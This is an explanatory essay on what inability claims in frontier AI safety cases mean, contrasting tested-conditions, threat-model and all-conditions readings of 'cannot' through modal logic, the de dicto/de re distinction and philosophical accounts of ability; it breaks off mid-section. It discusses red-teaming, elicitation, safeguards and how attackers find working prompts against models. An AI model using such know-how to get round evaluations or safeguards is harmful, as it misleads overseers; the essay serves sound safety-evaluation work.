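# When an AI system is said to be unable to do something: de dicto and de re readings of inability claims in safety cases

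## What does a safety case mean by saying that a model "cannot" do something?

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step the reasons and evidence for thinking that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Safety cases are long established in nuclear power and aviation, and since 2024 researchers have been working out how to write them for the most capable AI models. Many of these arguments, and many of the reports that companies publish alongside a new model, depend on the claim that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a power company's network. That claim has at least three meanings, which require very different evidence.

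Suppose evaluators give a model fifty attempts at breaking into a test network. The model has a web browser, a command line and a fixed computing budget, and it fails every time. The evaluators write that the model cannot break into the network.

On the *tested-conditions reading*, saying that a model "cannot" do a task means that it failed under every condition tested. A "condition" is everything about a trial other than the task and the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model): the prompt, the tools, any extra training, the number of attempts, the amount of computing power and the person operating the model. On the *threat-model reading*, the claim means that the model would fail under every condition that a specified actor with specified means could create, for example a criminal group with a few thousand dollars and a month to spend. On the *all-conditions reading*,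 it means that the model would fail under every possible condition.

The fifty failures establish the tested-conditions claim. They are also some evidence for the threat-model claim, and how much depends on how the evaluators' attempts compare with what the criminal group would do. They are far from establishing the all-conditions claim. If someone later gets the same model into the network with a better prompt, the all-conditions claim is false, but the tested-conditions claim is still true. Whether the threat-model claim is true then depends on whether the criminal group could also have found that prompt.

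Real sentences of this type tend to be more guarded, but they can still leave out the conditions. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5 that it treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known types of chemical and biological weapon, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. The sentence doesn't specify which tools the model has or who is using it. By contrast, OpenAI included conditions in a claim of ability when it wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "with the right tools and access". Conditions are easy to name in a claim of ability because one condition under which the model succeeds is enough to make the claim true, whereas a claim of inability has to cover a whole range of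 conditions, which the reader has to guess unless the writer states it.

### Claims, evidence and the tests in between

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, which state what has to be true for the system to count as safe enough; arguments that the system meets them; evidence for the arguments; and a scope, which states the conditions under which the case holds. The burden of proof is on the developer because the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe. In the paper's sketch for an imaginary model, the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. The scope includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and the developer has to write a new case once actual gains exceed the buffer.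 If a "cannot" in a safety case has conditions attached, the scope is a natural place to look for them.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how arguments connect to evidence, using an example safety case for the risk of cyberattacks. It defines a claim as a statement about the state of the world and arranges claims in layers. One claim near the top is that "the AI system cannot uplift cyberattackers", where uplift means raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled one. Goemans and colleagues concede that claims at this level tend to be vague and that nobody can prove them directly. A claim near the bottom is that the system did not score higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice", a person with one to three years of professional experience, on a set of tasks about finding vulnerabilities. Anyone with the scores can check this claim. The argument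 has to justify the step from "did not" in the lower claim to "cannot" in the higher one.

The scores come from a capability evaluation, a test of whether and how well a model can do a task. Evaluators face two difficulties that ordinary examiners mostly do not.

Evaluators cannot set the real task, because nobody can responsibly ask a model to help build a bioweapon and then grade the weapon. They therefore use a *proxy task*, a safe and gradable task that stands in for the dangerous one. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggest a few in *Safety Cases*. Scoring above 50 per cent on a set of questions about bioweapon development could stand in for the ability to guide a terrorist through the work. Setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, could stand in for the ability to earn money and survive on the internet independently. For cyber risk,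 Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system.

The other difficulty is that the score depends on how hard the evaluators work. *Elicitation* means getting a model to perform its best. It includes rewriting prompts, supplying tools, fine-tuning (a further round of training, often on worked examples of the task) and building *scaffolding*, which is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. If the elicitation is too weak, the test result falls below what the model could do, which is called *underelicitation*.

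A claim that a model "cannot" do something also needs to specify who is using the model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a code for developers of general-purpose AI models, defines elicitation in its glossary as technical work that enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range that "can likely be attained". An appendix makes the threat-model reading a duty for testers. Companies that sign the code undertake to at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario, and to match the tools and scaffolding that the model will have in its expected use.

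Goemans and colleagues use the same idea to define ordinary ("prosaic") underelicitation as elicitation that falls short of what the threat actor in the scenario could reasonably be foreseen to achieve. On their list of actors, a "Technical Non-Expert" has up to $1,000 and several weeks, while a well-resourced state spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation over years and may fine-tune the model on private data that the evaluators have never seen. So the same test results, for the same model and task, can justify "the model cannot do this" when the claim is about the non-expert but not when it is about the state.

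### The inability argument

Safety-case arguments that rely on this kind of claim are standardly called *inability* arguments. This is one of the categories into which Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer might give. They define an inability argument as one claiming that the system is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome "in any realistic deployment setting", even without safeguards. Their example is a robber who will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. The standard structure has six premises, given here in plain words.

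1. A red team, meaning testers who play the part of the attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause the unacceptable outcome if the system were free of restrictions, for instance because the developer had published the weights.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is also unable to carry out those strategies.
3. The system is unable to do the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, for example with demonstrations by people.
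4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the proxy tasks.
5. The system will remain unable to do them throughout the deployment window, the period for which the safety case applies, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the AI system at finding harmful strategies.

Most of the testing checks whether the system fails the proxy tasks after fine-tuning. Even there, the evaluators observe only that the system failed, while the premise is that it is "unable" to succeed. The other premises on the list extend the result from proxy tasks to real ones, from one method of elicitation to the system's full ability, from the week of the test to the whole deployment window, and from what the red team thought of to what anyone else might think of.

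Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the red team and malicious actors could be difficult to justify. They accept that a red team will miss some strategies and will probably not find the best scaffolding for any given task. They ask the developer to identify who the malicious actors might be, estimate their resources and motivation, and argue either that the red team is good enough by comparison or that the model is so far from the dangerous capability that better scaffolding would be unlikely to close the gap.

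This shows that "any realistic deployment setting" covers far more than any team of evaluators tests, but far less than every possible condition. It includes a system running on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power, and one whose weights anybody can download and train further. "Realistic" excludes conditions that nobody is likely to bring about, the deployment window excludes techniques that arrive after it closes, and the red team is compared with actual people who have limited money and time. The definition is closest to the threat-model reading, and it leaves the developer to specify the actor.

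It is easy to lose hold of that scope, and the explanation of the infant robber is a good place to watch it happen. Clymer and colleagues first write that an inability argument claims the robber is incapable of the theft "regardless of the other features of the environment". That is the wording of the all-conditions reading. A few lines later they write that the AI systems of early 2024 seem incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any environment in which they could plausibly end up, which is a good deal weaker and is what the six premises are built to support. The analogy pulls toward the stronger version, since no choice of tools or instructions would turn a baby into a burglar. (Babies do grow up, which is roughly what the premise about the deployment window is there to deal with.)

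### "Not capable" with safeguards and without them

The words "not capable" also appear in control arguments, another of the categories in Clymer and colleagues, but there they cover different conditions. In Goemans and colleagues' comparison, someone making an inability argument claims that the system is not capable of X "even absent any safeguards", while someone making a control argument claims that it is not capable of X "given existing safeguards".

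If safeguards only take options away, the inability claim entails the control claim, but the control claim does not entail the inability claim. In the June 2026 system card that covers Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold, called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that without safeguards Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. The sentence "Mythos 5 cannot give such actors significant uplift" would therefore contradict Anthropic if it were about the model without safeguards, but it might well be true of the model with them on. A reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell which claim it makes.

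An inability claim that holds "absent any safeguards" does not depend on safeguards, but it can still depend on other features of the setting, such as who is using the model, with what scaffolding and with what resources. Goemans and colleagues address this with a separate definition of a "realistic setting", which limits the enhancements to practical and typical ones and the resources to those that real users would have.

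### What the tests support and what a release needs

These distinctions matter more because inability claims also appear outside formal safety cases. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the British government's AI Security Institute's short account of the cyber template for general readers, describes inability as the implicit argument whenever evaluators use capability tests to show that a system is safe. Google DeepMind's approach fits that description. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that developers would typically use dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that the model lacks the capabilities that misuse requires, so no mitigations are needed. Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the capability thresholds counts as an acceptable risk for deployment because it "should not possess the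 capabilities" needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

For a weak enough model, the choice of reading makes little practical difference. If a system fails even at very easy versions of a task, evaluators and a criminal group would both fail to get it to do the task, and a state probably would too. The AI Security Institute thinks its template gives a good argument in such cases, and advises that confidence should fall as test results approach the thresholds. Several current models are near or past those thresholds. Anthropic's hesitation over Mythos 5 is one sign of this. GPT-6 Astra has reached the level that OpenAI calls Critical for cybersecurity, so a safety case for that model can no longer rest on an inability to carry out cyberattacks.

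Near a threshold, an inability claim can be true on one of the three readings and false on another, and different people rely on different readings. The tests support the tested-conditions reading. People deciding whether to release the model need the threat-model reading, because the harm depends on what others will be able to get the model to do. Google DeepMind warns that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company puts into assessing risk. The published claim often describes the capability as something the model has or lacks, without mentioning conditions, so a reader outside the field can easily take it in the all-conditions sense, for which nobody has offered evidence.

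## What are the de dicto and de re readings of "cannot"?

Logicians use a notation that helps show how one "cannot" can have several meanings. In it, □A means "it is necessary that A" and ◇A means "it is possible that A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* explains both in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things could be. □A is true if A is true in every world, and ◇A is true if A is true in at least one. "A cannot happen" is then ¬◇A (it is not possible that A) or, equivalently, □¬A (it is necessary that not-A). For tests of an AI model, it is enough to picture each world as a way a trial could go, such as with or without a web browser, or with a different prompt.

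The *scope* of □ is the part of the sentence it governs. In □(A → B), the scope is the whole conditional, so the formula means that "if A, then B" holds in every world. In A → □B, the scope is only B, so it means that if A is true in this world, B is true in every world. The two are hard to tell apart in English because speakers put "necessarily" near the verb whichever one they mean. The "can" in "cannot" is also next to the verb.

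### A standing man can sit

Aristotle illustrated this ambiguity in *On Sophistical Refutations* with the sentence "A man can walk while sitting". If we combine the words, the sentence means that a man has the power to walk and sit at the same time, which nobody has. If we divide them, it means that a man who is sitting has the power to walk, which is true of most people who are sitting.

Medieval logicians used a similar sentence, "A standing man can sit", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Modality* (1999) discusses. In the *composite* or *de dicto* ("about what is said") sense, the possibility applies to the whole statement "that a standing man is sitting". The sentence then means that a man could sit and stand at the same time, which is false. In the *divided* or *de re* ("about the thing") sense, the speaker first picks out the man and then ascribes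 the possibility to him. The sentence then means that a man who is now standing could sit, which is true. Peter Abelard introduced the systematic distinction in the twelfth century. According to The Logic Museum's *De dicto*, William of Ockham pointed out that Latin can mark the difference by putting the subject in a different case. English requires awkward paraphrases, such as "every man's being an animal is necessary".

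With "cannot" in place of "can", the truth values swap. "A standing man cannot sit" is true in the composite sense and false in the divided sense. Suppose the evaluators from the earlier example turn off the model's browser and command line, watch it fail another fifty times, and write, "A model without tools cannot break into the network." In the composite sense, this means that no model could be without tools and also break in. In the divided sense, it means that this model, which currently has no tools, could not break in no matter what it was given. The evaluators have some evidence for the composite claim but hardly any for the divided one, since they never gave the model anything.

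Medieval authors disagreed about what "a standing man can sit" means in the divided sense. Many took it to mean that he can sit *at another time*, because they thought that whatever is the case at a given moment is necessary at that moment. Others took it to mean that he could have been sitting at the very moment when he was standing. John Duns Scotus developed the second reading into a general theory, in which a thing is contingent "because its opposite could be actual at the very moment when it occurs".

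Scotus's version is more useful for AI evaluations. If nobody ever gives the model a browser, it may never break in, but it may still be true that it would have broken in during Tuesday's trial with one. Some ancient philosophers went further than the "another time" reading and held that types of things that never happen are impossible. On that view, it is never wrong to deny a capability that nobody ever elicits. Evaluators who worry about underelicitation assume that this view is mistaken.

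### The modal scope fallacy

The invalid inference from the composite sense to the divided sense can look like a proof. Let T stand for "the model has no tools" and X for "the model breaks into the network".

1. □(T → ¬X). Necessarily, if the model has no tools, it does not break in.
2. T. The model has no tools.
3. Therefore, □¬X. Necessarily, the model does not break in.

This is the *modal scope fallacy*. In line 1, □ applies to the whole conditional, but in line 3 it applies only to the second half. We can prove the argument invalid with a set of just two worlds in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

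| World | T (no tools) | X (breaks in) | T → ¬X |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (actual) | true | false | true |
| w₂ | false | true | true |

Line 1 is true because the conditional holds in both worlds. In w₁, the actual world, the model has no tools and fails to break in. In w₂ the model has tools, so the conditional is automatically true because its "if" clause is false. Line 2 is true because the model has no tools in w₁. Line 3 is false because in w₂ the model breaks in.

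Lines 1 and 2 do imply ¬X, that the model does not in fact break in. Whatever is necessary is true, so line 1 implies T → ¬X, and ¬X then follows from line 2.

To get □¬X, we would have to replace line 2 with the stronger premise □T, which means that the model could not have had tools. A developer might try to defend this, for example by arguing that it keeps the weights on its own servers and blocks every connection to other software. But the argument would then depend on safeguards that keep tools away from the model, and an inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues define it, has to work without safeguards.

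*'The' Modal Fallacy* (Swartz, 1993) gives an everyday example. If Swartz's brother Paul has a daughter and two sons, he must have at least one son. Paul does have a daughter and two sons, but it doesn't follow that he must have a son, because he could have had none. Swartz blames a habit, found in English and several other languages, of attaching a modal word such as "must" to the second half of a conditional when it applies to the whole. He calls the result a *relative* necessity, meaning that having a son is necessary only given the rest of the description. In the same way, breaking in may be impossible *given* that the model has no tools.

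Swartz also draws a parallel with probability that fits test scores well. Suppose that Josephine has pneumonia, is in her eighties and has congestive heart failure. The recovery rate is 98 per cent for pneumonia patients overall, 23 per cent for those of her age, and 11 per cent for those with congestive heart failure. All three rates can be correct, but each applies to a group, and we cannot call any of them simply Josephine's chance of recovery. Similarly, if a model succeeds in none of its attempts without tools and in 40 per cent of them with a browser, neither figure is its success rate apart from those conditions.

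The Fallacy Files' *Modal Scope Fallacy* explains why people accept this kind of argument, using an example about knowledge and certainty. The first premise is obviously true only if the modal word has wide scope, but the argument is valid only if it has narrow scope. A reader who doesn't notice the two versions credits the argument with both an obviously true premise and validity. In the case of the model, the narrow-scope version of line 1 is T → □¬X, meaning that if the model has no tools, it could not break in under any circumstances. This premise makes the argument valid, but nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept the premise.

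I don't think many people would write out those three lines in a safety case.

 

The slip is more likely when someone summarises a result and leaves out "without tools". Swartz warns that an argument may be valid even if its symbolic form is invalid, because the translation into symbols may have left something out. A safety case may well include a further premise, such as the coverage premise that if the model could succeed under any condition that matters, it would have succeeded under at least one tested condition. With a premise like that, the step from the tests to a broader "cannot" may be justified.

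Line 1 also goes beyond the tests, so even evaluators who keep strictly to the composite sense are generalising. "Without tools" does not specify the prompt, the number of attempts or any extra training, so the model has no tools in a great many worlds, and fifty trials cover only a few of them.

### Why the Latin labels switch places

So far, the strong claim has been the de re one because we started with the model. If we start with the conditions instead, the strong claim is the de dicto one.

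Let S(c) mean that the model succeeds under condition c, and let ∃c mean "there is a condition c such that". The strong claim is □¬∃c S(c), or "necessarily, no condition yields success". This claim is de re with respect to the model, because the speaker picks out these weights and says that no condition could make them succeed. It is de dicto with respect to conditions, because the speaker has not picked out any particular condition. The narrow claim is de dicto with respect to the model and de re with respect to conditions.

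| Claim | Starting with the model | Starting with the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | De re: of these weights, no condition could make them succeed | De dicto: necessarily, no condition whatever yields success |
| Narrow | De dicto: necessarily, a model held to the tested conditions fails | De re: of each tested condition, the model could not succeed under it |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* shows that philosophers use the terms in at least three ways. On the syntactic version, a claim is de re if a pronoun or variable inside the scope of the modal word refers back to something outside it. On the semantic version, a claim is de re if we can swap one name for another name of the same thing without affecting the truth of the sentence. On the metaphysical version, a claim is de re *with respect to* an object if it directly attributes a property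 to that object. Under this last definition, the strong claim can have both labels because it is de re with respect to the weights but not with respect to any condition.

The labels "de dicto" and "de re" also can't distinguish all three readings, because the threat-model reading is weaker than the strong claim and usually broader than the narrow one. The names "tested-conditions", "threat-model" and "all-conditions" describe what each claim covers, so they apply regardless of word order.

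### "The best current model"

The phrase that picks out the model can also be ambiguous. The encyclopedia's example is "The shortest spy might not have been a spy". This is false if it means that there could have been a shortest spy who was not a spy, but presumably true if it means that the person who is in fact the shortest spy might have had a different job. The same ambiguity arises with time, since the person who is now the shortest spy was once a baby and not yet a spy.

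Suppose evaluators write in July that "the best current model cannot break into the network". They tested particular weights, which were the best available in July. Someone who reads the sentence in December may take it to be about the best model in December, which the evaluators may never have seen. The phrase "the deployed model" is riskier still, because a developer can replace the weights behind a product while keeping its name, and readers then can't tell from the sentence that it is out of date.

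A person who fine-tunes a copy of the model also changes its weights, but safety cases treat that as one of the conditions and consider what somebody could make from the weights the developer tested. When the developer ships an update, the starting weights are different, and the old test results apply only to the earlier ones. This affects Clymer and colleagues' premise that the system will remain unable to do the proxy tasks throughout the deployment window. If "the system" means whatever is running under that name, the premise has to cover weights that may not exist yet.

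A description can also add a condition to a claim. Swartz asks whether someone could have murdered your great-grandfather before he had any children. The answer is yes if "your great-grandfather" only picks out a certain man, but no if the man has to fit the description, because a man who dies childless is nobody's great-grandfather. Similarly, whether the model without tools could have broken into the network depends on how the description is read. The answer may be yes if "the model without tools" only picks out the model, but it may be no if the model has to stay without tools. As in the example of the standing man, the ambiguity is in the subject of the sentence.

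### "We know of no condition that works"

Careful writers often avoid "cannot" and report what they know. But there are two things they might report, and they sound alike. If K means "the evaluators know that", the two are:

- ¬∃c K S(c): there is no condition of which the evaluators know that the model succeeds under it. In plain English, "we know of no condition that works."
- K¬∃c S(c): the evaluators know that there is no condition under which the model succeeds. In plain English, "we know that no condition works."

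The second entails the first, because if the evaluators know that no condition works, then none does, and nobody can know of one that does. But the first can be true when the second is false, as a story about a bank robber shows.

*Constructive Knowledge*, by Jamroga and Ågotnes, describes a robber standing in front of a safe. The banker has set the code to 23087. The robber knows that some code opens the safe, but does not know which. In epistemic logic, a person knows something if it is true in every situation that the person cannot tell apart from the actual one. In every such situation some code opens the safe, so the robber knows *that* a working code exists. But no single code works in all of them, so the robber can truthfully say "I know of no code that opens this safe."

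Evaluators can be in the same position. They can truthfully write that they know of no condition under which the model succeeds, whether they have shown that there isn't one or have no idea whether there is. They can even write it truthfully when they are fairly sure that there is one, because better scaffolding has helped with similar tasks, but can't say what that scaffolding would look like. As long as the list of possible conditions is fixed, the weaker and stronger claims differ only in where the "not" goes. The weaker claim is that, for each condition, the evaluators do *not know* that it works, while the stronger claim is that they *know* that it does *not* work.

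Sometimes "cannot" is a claim about evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* gives the example "Mary cannot be in London (she would have called me)". The speaker means that her evidence rules out Mary's being in London, not that Mary is unable to travel there. An evaluator might similarly mean that the model cannot have the capability, because it would have shown up in the tests. That reason is a version of the coverage premise, and the "cannot" is only as well supported as that premise. This kind of "cannot" also depends on who is speaking. A developer with thousands of private test results may be entitled to say it when a reader who has seen only the summary is not.

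### What attackers have to know

The robber's problem also matters for the threat-model reading, which covers every condition that a given actor *could* create. In one sense, a criminal group could create any condition that consists of typing a prompt, since anybody with a keyboard can type anything. But if that were enough, the threat-model reading would cover every possible prompt, including ones that nobody would ever think of.

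Jamroga and Ågotnes criticise an earlier logic for a similar mistake. In that logic, the robber has the strategy "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if the code is 00001, type 00001", and so on, but the robber cannot follow it because the vault looks the same whatever the code is. Jamroga and Ågotnes argue that being able to achieve something should imply having enough control and knowledge to identify a strategy and carry it out. Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Knowing How to Play*, make the same point with a blind person who wants a lamp to be on. Either flipping the switch or leaving it alone will work, but the person does not know which, because they do not know whether the lamp is already lit. Herzig and Troquard connect this to the older distinction between the de re reading, "there is an action that the person knows will work", and the de dicto reading, "the person knows that some action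 will work".

An attacker does not have to know the right prompt in advance. If the robber types the wrong code, the vault door closes and the robber is trapped, but an attacker whose prompt fails has usually lost a little time and money and can try another. The attacker can identify and carry out the strategy "keep trying until something works" as long as the budget lasts and nobody closes the account. The attacker may not have to search at all. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company that hires consultants to work out a production plan, which the company then only has to follow. An attacker could similarly use a working prompt that a stranger has posted online.

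So a threat-model claim should cover the conditions that the actor already knows about, could find with its resources, or could get from somebody else. It can leave out a prompt that would work but that nobody could realistically find.

### Is it really a matter of scope?

Much of this has a simpler explanation. When the host of a dinner says "Everybody is here", she means everybody on the guest list. Her listeners work out the *domain*, the set of things that "everybody" covers. Perhaps "no condition makes the model succeed" works in the same way. It would then have a single logical form, and the three readings would differ only in whether the domain is the tested conditions, the conditions that a certain actor could create, or all conditions.

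For the contrast between the three readings, I think this is right.

The domain explanation covers all three readings with one formula and predicts which claims entail which. A claim about all conditions entails the other two because its domain includes theirs. A threat-model claim entails the tested-conditions claim only if the actor could have created every condition the evaluators tested.

If the same conditions exist in every world, then "necessarily, no condition yields success" and "of each condition, necessarily, it does not yield success" are equivalent. Both mean that no condition yields success in any world. Moving □ past "no condition" therefore makes no difference, and the gap between the strong and narrow claims comes entirely from the words "tested" and "whatever".

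Even the modal scope fallacy can be put in these terms. □(T → ¬X) is true if the model fails in every world where it has no tools, so its "necessarily" in effect covers only those worlds. *Relative Necessity Reformulated* (Hale and Leech, 2016) calls defining relative necessity with this kind of conditional the standard account, and contrasts it with the logician Lloyd Humberstone's view, which treats each kind of relative necessity as a claim about a restricted range of worlds. On either account, someone who commits the fallacy starts with a restricted claim and drops the restriction.

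The two explanations can also be hard to tell apart. In *Quantifier Domain Selection and Pseudo-Scope*, the linguist von Fintel (1999) explores whether the same formal device could account for both restricted domains and phrases that only appear to take wide scope. Restricting the domain to one item removes the difference in scope. If only one code were possible, and the robber knew which, then knowing that some code works would be the same as knowing of a code that it works.

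But the domain explanation does not cover everything. "We know of no condition that works" and "we know that no condition works" can differ in meaning even when they are about the same conditions. "The best current model" is ambiguous about which weights the speaker means, even if the speaker lists the conditions carefully. And the equivalence above holds only if the same conditions exist in every world, which is doubtful when people keep building new tools. Every tool that now exists may be one the model could not succeed with, even if somebody could build one that would work.

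The threat-model reading raises a further problem, because the conditions within an actor's reach change as the actor works. Suppose a criminal group could not get the model to break into the network within a month, whatever it did, but could spend that month building software that would put success one more month away. Then "the group cannot do it within a month" is true today and may be false in a month's time. Hale and Leech show that the standard account has trouble with cases like this. Given the common assumption that whatever is absolutely necessary is necessarily so, the account implies the same for relative necessity. In the example, this means that if the group cannot succeed within a month of today, nothing it does this month could bring success within a month of then. Humberstone's approach avoids this because it allows the range of worlds within reach to vary with the starting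 point. A safety case that lists an attacker's options only once, at the start of a long deployment, makes the same simplification as the standard account.

Choosing a domain cannot turn a record of trials into a claim about what is possible. If the domain is the fifty trials that the evaluators ran, "no success in any of them" means only that the model *did not* succeed. Saying that it *could not* have succeeded, even under those same conditions, makes a claim about trials that nobody ran, such as a fifty-first attempt with the same prompt and tools.

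## What does "cannot" hold fixed when it is said of a model?

A claim about a fifty-first attempt concerns a trial that never took place, so its meaning depends on what that trial must share with the fifty that did. Presumably the model must have the same weights, but it is less clear whether it must also have the same prompt or the same lack of a browser. *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, by the philosopher David Lewis (1976), gives a well-known account of how "can" depends on such choices. In Lewis's view, to say that something can happen is to say that its happening is compatible with certain facts. Context determines which facts, though not always clearly.

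Lewis's example is speaking Finnish. An ape can't do it, given the facts about its larynx and nervous system. Lewis can, given the corresponding facts about his own, but he can't if we also hold fixed that he never learned the language. Lewis adds that "ability", "capacity", "power" and "potentiality" all shift in the same way. So a developer who replaces "the model cannot do this" with "the model lacks this capability" has not made the claim any clearer.

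The all-conditions reading of "cannot" holds only the weights fixed, while the other two readings also hold fixed facts about the actor or the tests. Each added fact can only rule out possibilities, so it makes "cannot" easier to establish and less informative.

"Cannot" becomes trivial if we hold enough facts fixed. Lewis imagines Tim, who travels back in time to shoot his grandfather in 1921. Tim can do it relative to the facts that he has a good rifle, plenty of practice and a clear line of fire, but not relative to the fact that his grandfather died in bed in 1957. Lewis accepts both statements and objects only to wavering between them within an argument. Similarly, relative to the fact that all fifty attempts failed, the model could not have succeeded in any of them, but we learn nothing about the model from this. Lewis also points out that people often fail at things they are able to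 do, because success can take luck as well as ability.

### Objections to Lewis

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, takes Lewis to mean that a person can do something, relative to certain facts, if and only if those facts are *logically* compatible with the person's doing it. Garrett gives three counterexamples. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it and with having an ape's larynx, however unlikely either combination is. Garrett's speaking Finnish is also logically compatible with Donald Trump's being President, but it would be absurd to conclude that Garrett can speak Finnish relative to that fact.

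Facts about the future cause trouble too. If nobody is going to kill the President next year, that fact is incompatible with anyone's doing so, but it doesn't follow that nobody can. (Garrett also finds a version of the modal scope fallacy in Lewis's own argument that Tim cannot kill his grandfather.)

The first two counterexamples are much weaker if the laws of nature, including those that govern how people learn languages, are held fixed. The other examples show that the facts held fixed must also be relevant. For example, a model's release on a Tuesday is compatible with its breaking into a network, but that doesn't make the model able to break in.

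Garrett thinks we can either keep the idea that "can" is relative to background facts and find a better account of the relation, or give up relativity, as the philosopher James Van Cleve seems to recommend. Van Cleve complains that on Lewis's theory there is no answer to whether a man menaced by a crocodile can escape, only answers relative to different sets of facts. Someone deciding whether to release a model may feel the same impatience. But the man's situation determines which facts matter, such as how fast he can run and how close the crocodile is. Similarly, the plan for a release largely determines which facts matter, because it sets who will have access to the model and on what terms. None of Garrett's counterexamples shows that we can assess a "cannot" without knowing such facts.

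### Kinds of ability

Philosophers have named some common choices about what to hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player miles from a court and without a racket. She has the *general* ability to serve but lacks the *specific* ability, which requires that nothing stand between her and a serve. Likewise, a model that can write working attack code with a command line keeps the general ability but loses the specific one when someone switches the command line off.

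An agent can exercise a *global* ability in a wide range of circumstances and a *local* ability only in a narrow range. A model has a global ability to find a security flaw if it succeeds with almost any sensible prompt, and a local one if it succeeds only with one elaborate piece of scaffolding. Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, argues that writers on free will sometimes conflate this distinction with the previous one, although the two are independent.

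A thing's *narrow* abilities depend only on its internal makeup, while its *wide* abilities also depend on its surroundings. Suppose a developer keeps one copy of a model on a sealed machine and another on a server with internet access. The copies have the same narrow abilities, but only the second has the wide ability to break into somebody's network.

A model that lacks one kind of ability may still have another. Unplugging a cable is enough to remove the model's specific ability, or its wide one. A model can lack the global ability to find a flaw and still have the local one, which may be all an attacker needs, since attackers choose the circumstances. Anyone who downloads the weights gets all of the model's narrow abilities, including any the developer never noticed.

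### Where the model ends

Before deciding what to hold fixed about a model's surroundings, we have to decide what belongs to the model. The most detailed treatment, Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), identifies a language model with its parameters and architecture, or in other words with the mathematical function it computes. This function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that could come next.

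Everything else is a background condition. This includes the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the procedure that uses the scores to pick the next token. It also includes hidden instructions from the developer, content filters, connections to other software, and the *prompting strategy*, which is any rule for turning a question into an input. Harding and Sharadin compare these conditions to the lighting in a room where Kevin, their imaginary expert, tries to tell Ming vases from forgeries, because poor light may make him fail without removing his skill.

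They regard the boundary as largely conventional, and suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations. They also think very complex scaffolding may create a new model. Both suggestions could cause problems in a safety case. If every evaluator has to use an interface with the same content filter, the filter starts to count as part of "the model", and "the model cannot do this" may be false of the weights alone. If elaborate scaffolding makes a new model, a developer could truthfully say that the original cannot break into the network while someone's agent, built on the same weights, is doing so.

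Fine-tuning raises the same problem. Harding and Sharadin hold that it produces a different model, whereas safety cases treat it as one of the background conditions. So a claim that covers every background condition in Harding and Sharadin's sense doesn't cover fine-tuned copies. They do allow that success after a small amount of fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, and they suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

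### Some conditions or every condition

With the boundary drawn, Harding and Sharadin state what they call the *orthodox* analysis of ability, which they believe most people in machine learning assume. A model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across queries, where a query is one instance of the task. If B stands for a set of background conditions and R(B) means that the model reliably succeeds in B, the analysis and its negation are:

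- The model can do the task: ∃B R(B). In at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds.
- The model cannot do the task: ∀B ¬R(B). In every set of conditions, it does not reliably succeed.

On this analysis, negating "can" gives the all-conditions reading, so "cannot" has that meaning without added words like "under any circumstances".

The analysis reflects cognitive scientists' distinction between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, its use on a given occasion. A child who understands that other people can have false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because she doesn't follow the wording of the question. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that can't answer such a test in the required format may still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to different completions of the text.

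According to Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, nearly all current evaluations report simple aggregate scores, which treats a model's capability as its average performance. Suppose a model succeeds in 90 per cent of trials with one kind of scaffolding and in none with nine other kinds. Its average across the ten kinds is 9 per cent, which suggests a weak model, but on the orthodox analysis it can do the task.

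Averaging makes sense if the differences between trials are random noise. Jo and Wilson argue that for AI systems these differences are often not random, because the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding text can all shift scores systematically. To estimate capability despite the effect of phrasing, they have to assume that this effect averages out to zero over the natural ways of asking a question. That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker will look for the phrasing that works best.

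### What is 23 + 34?

Harding and Sharadin think the orthodox analysis makes ability too easy to have. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly answers 57, but this is no evidence that it can add. Nor would it be evidence that the model can add if it happened to pick 57 when asked for a random number between 50 and 60.

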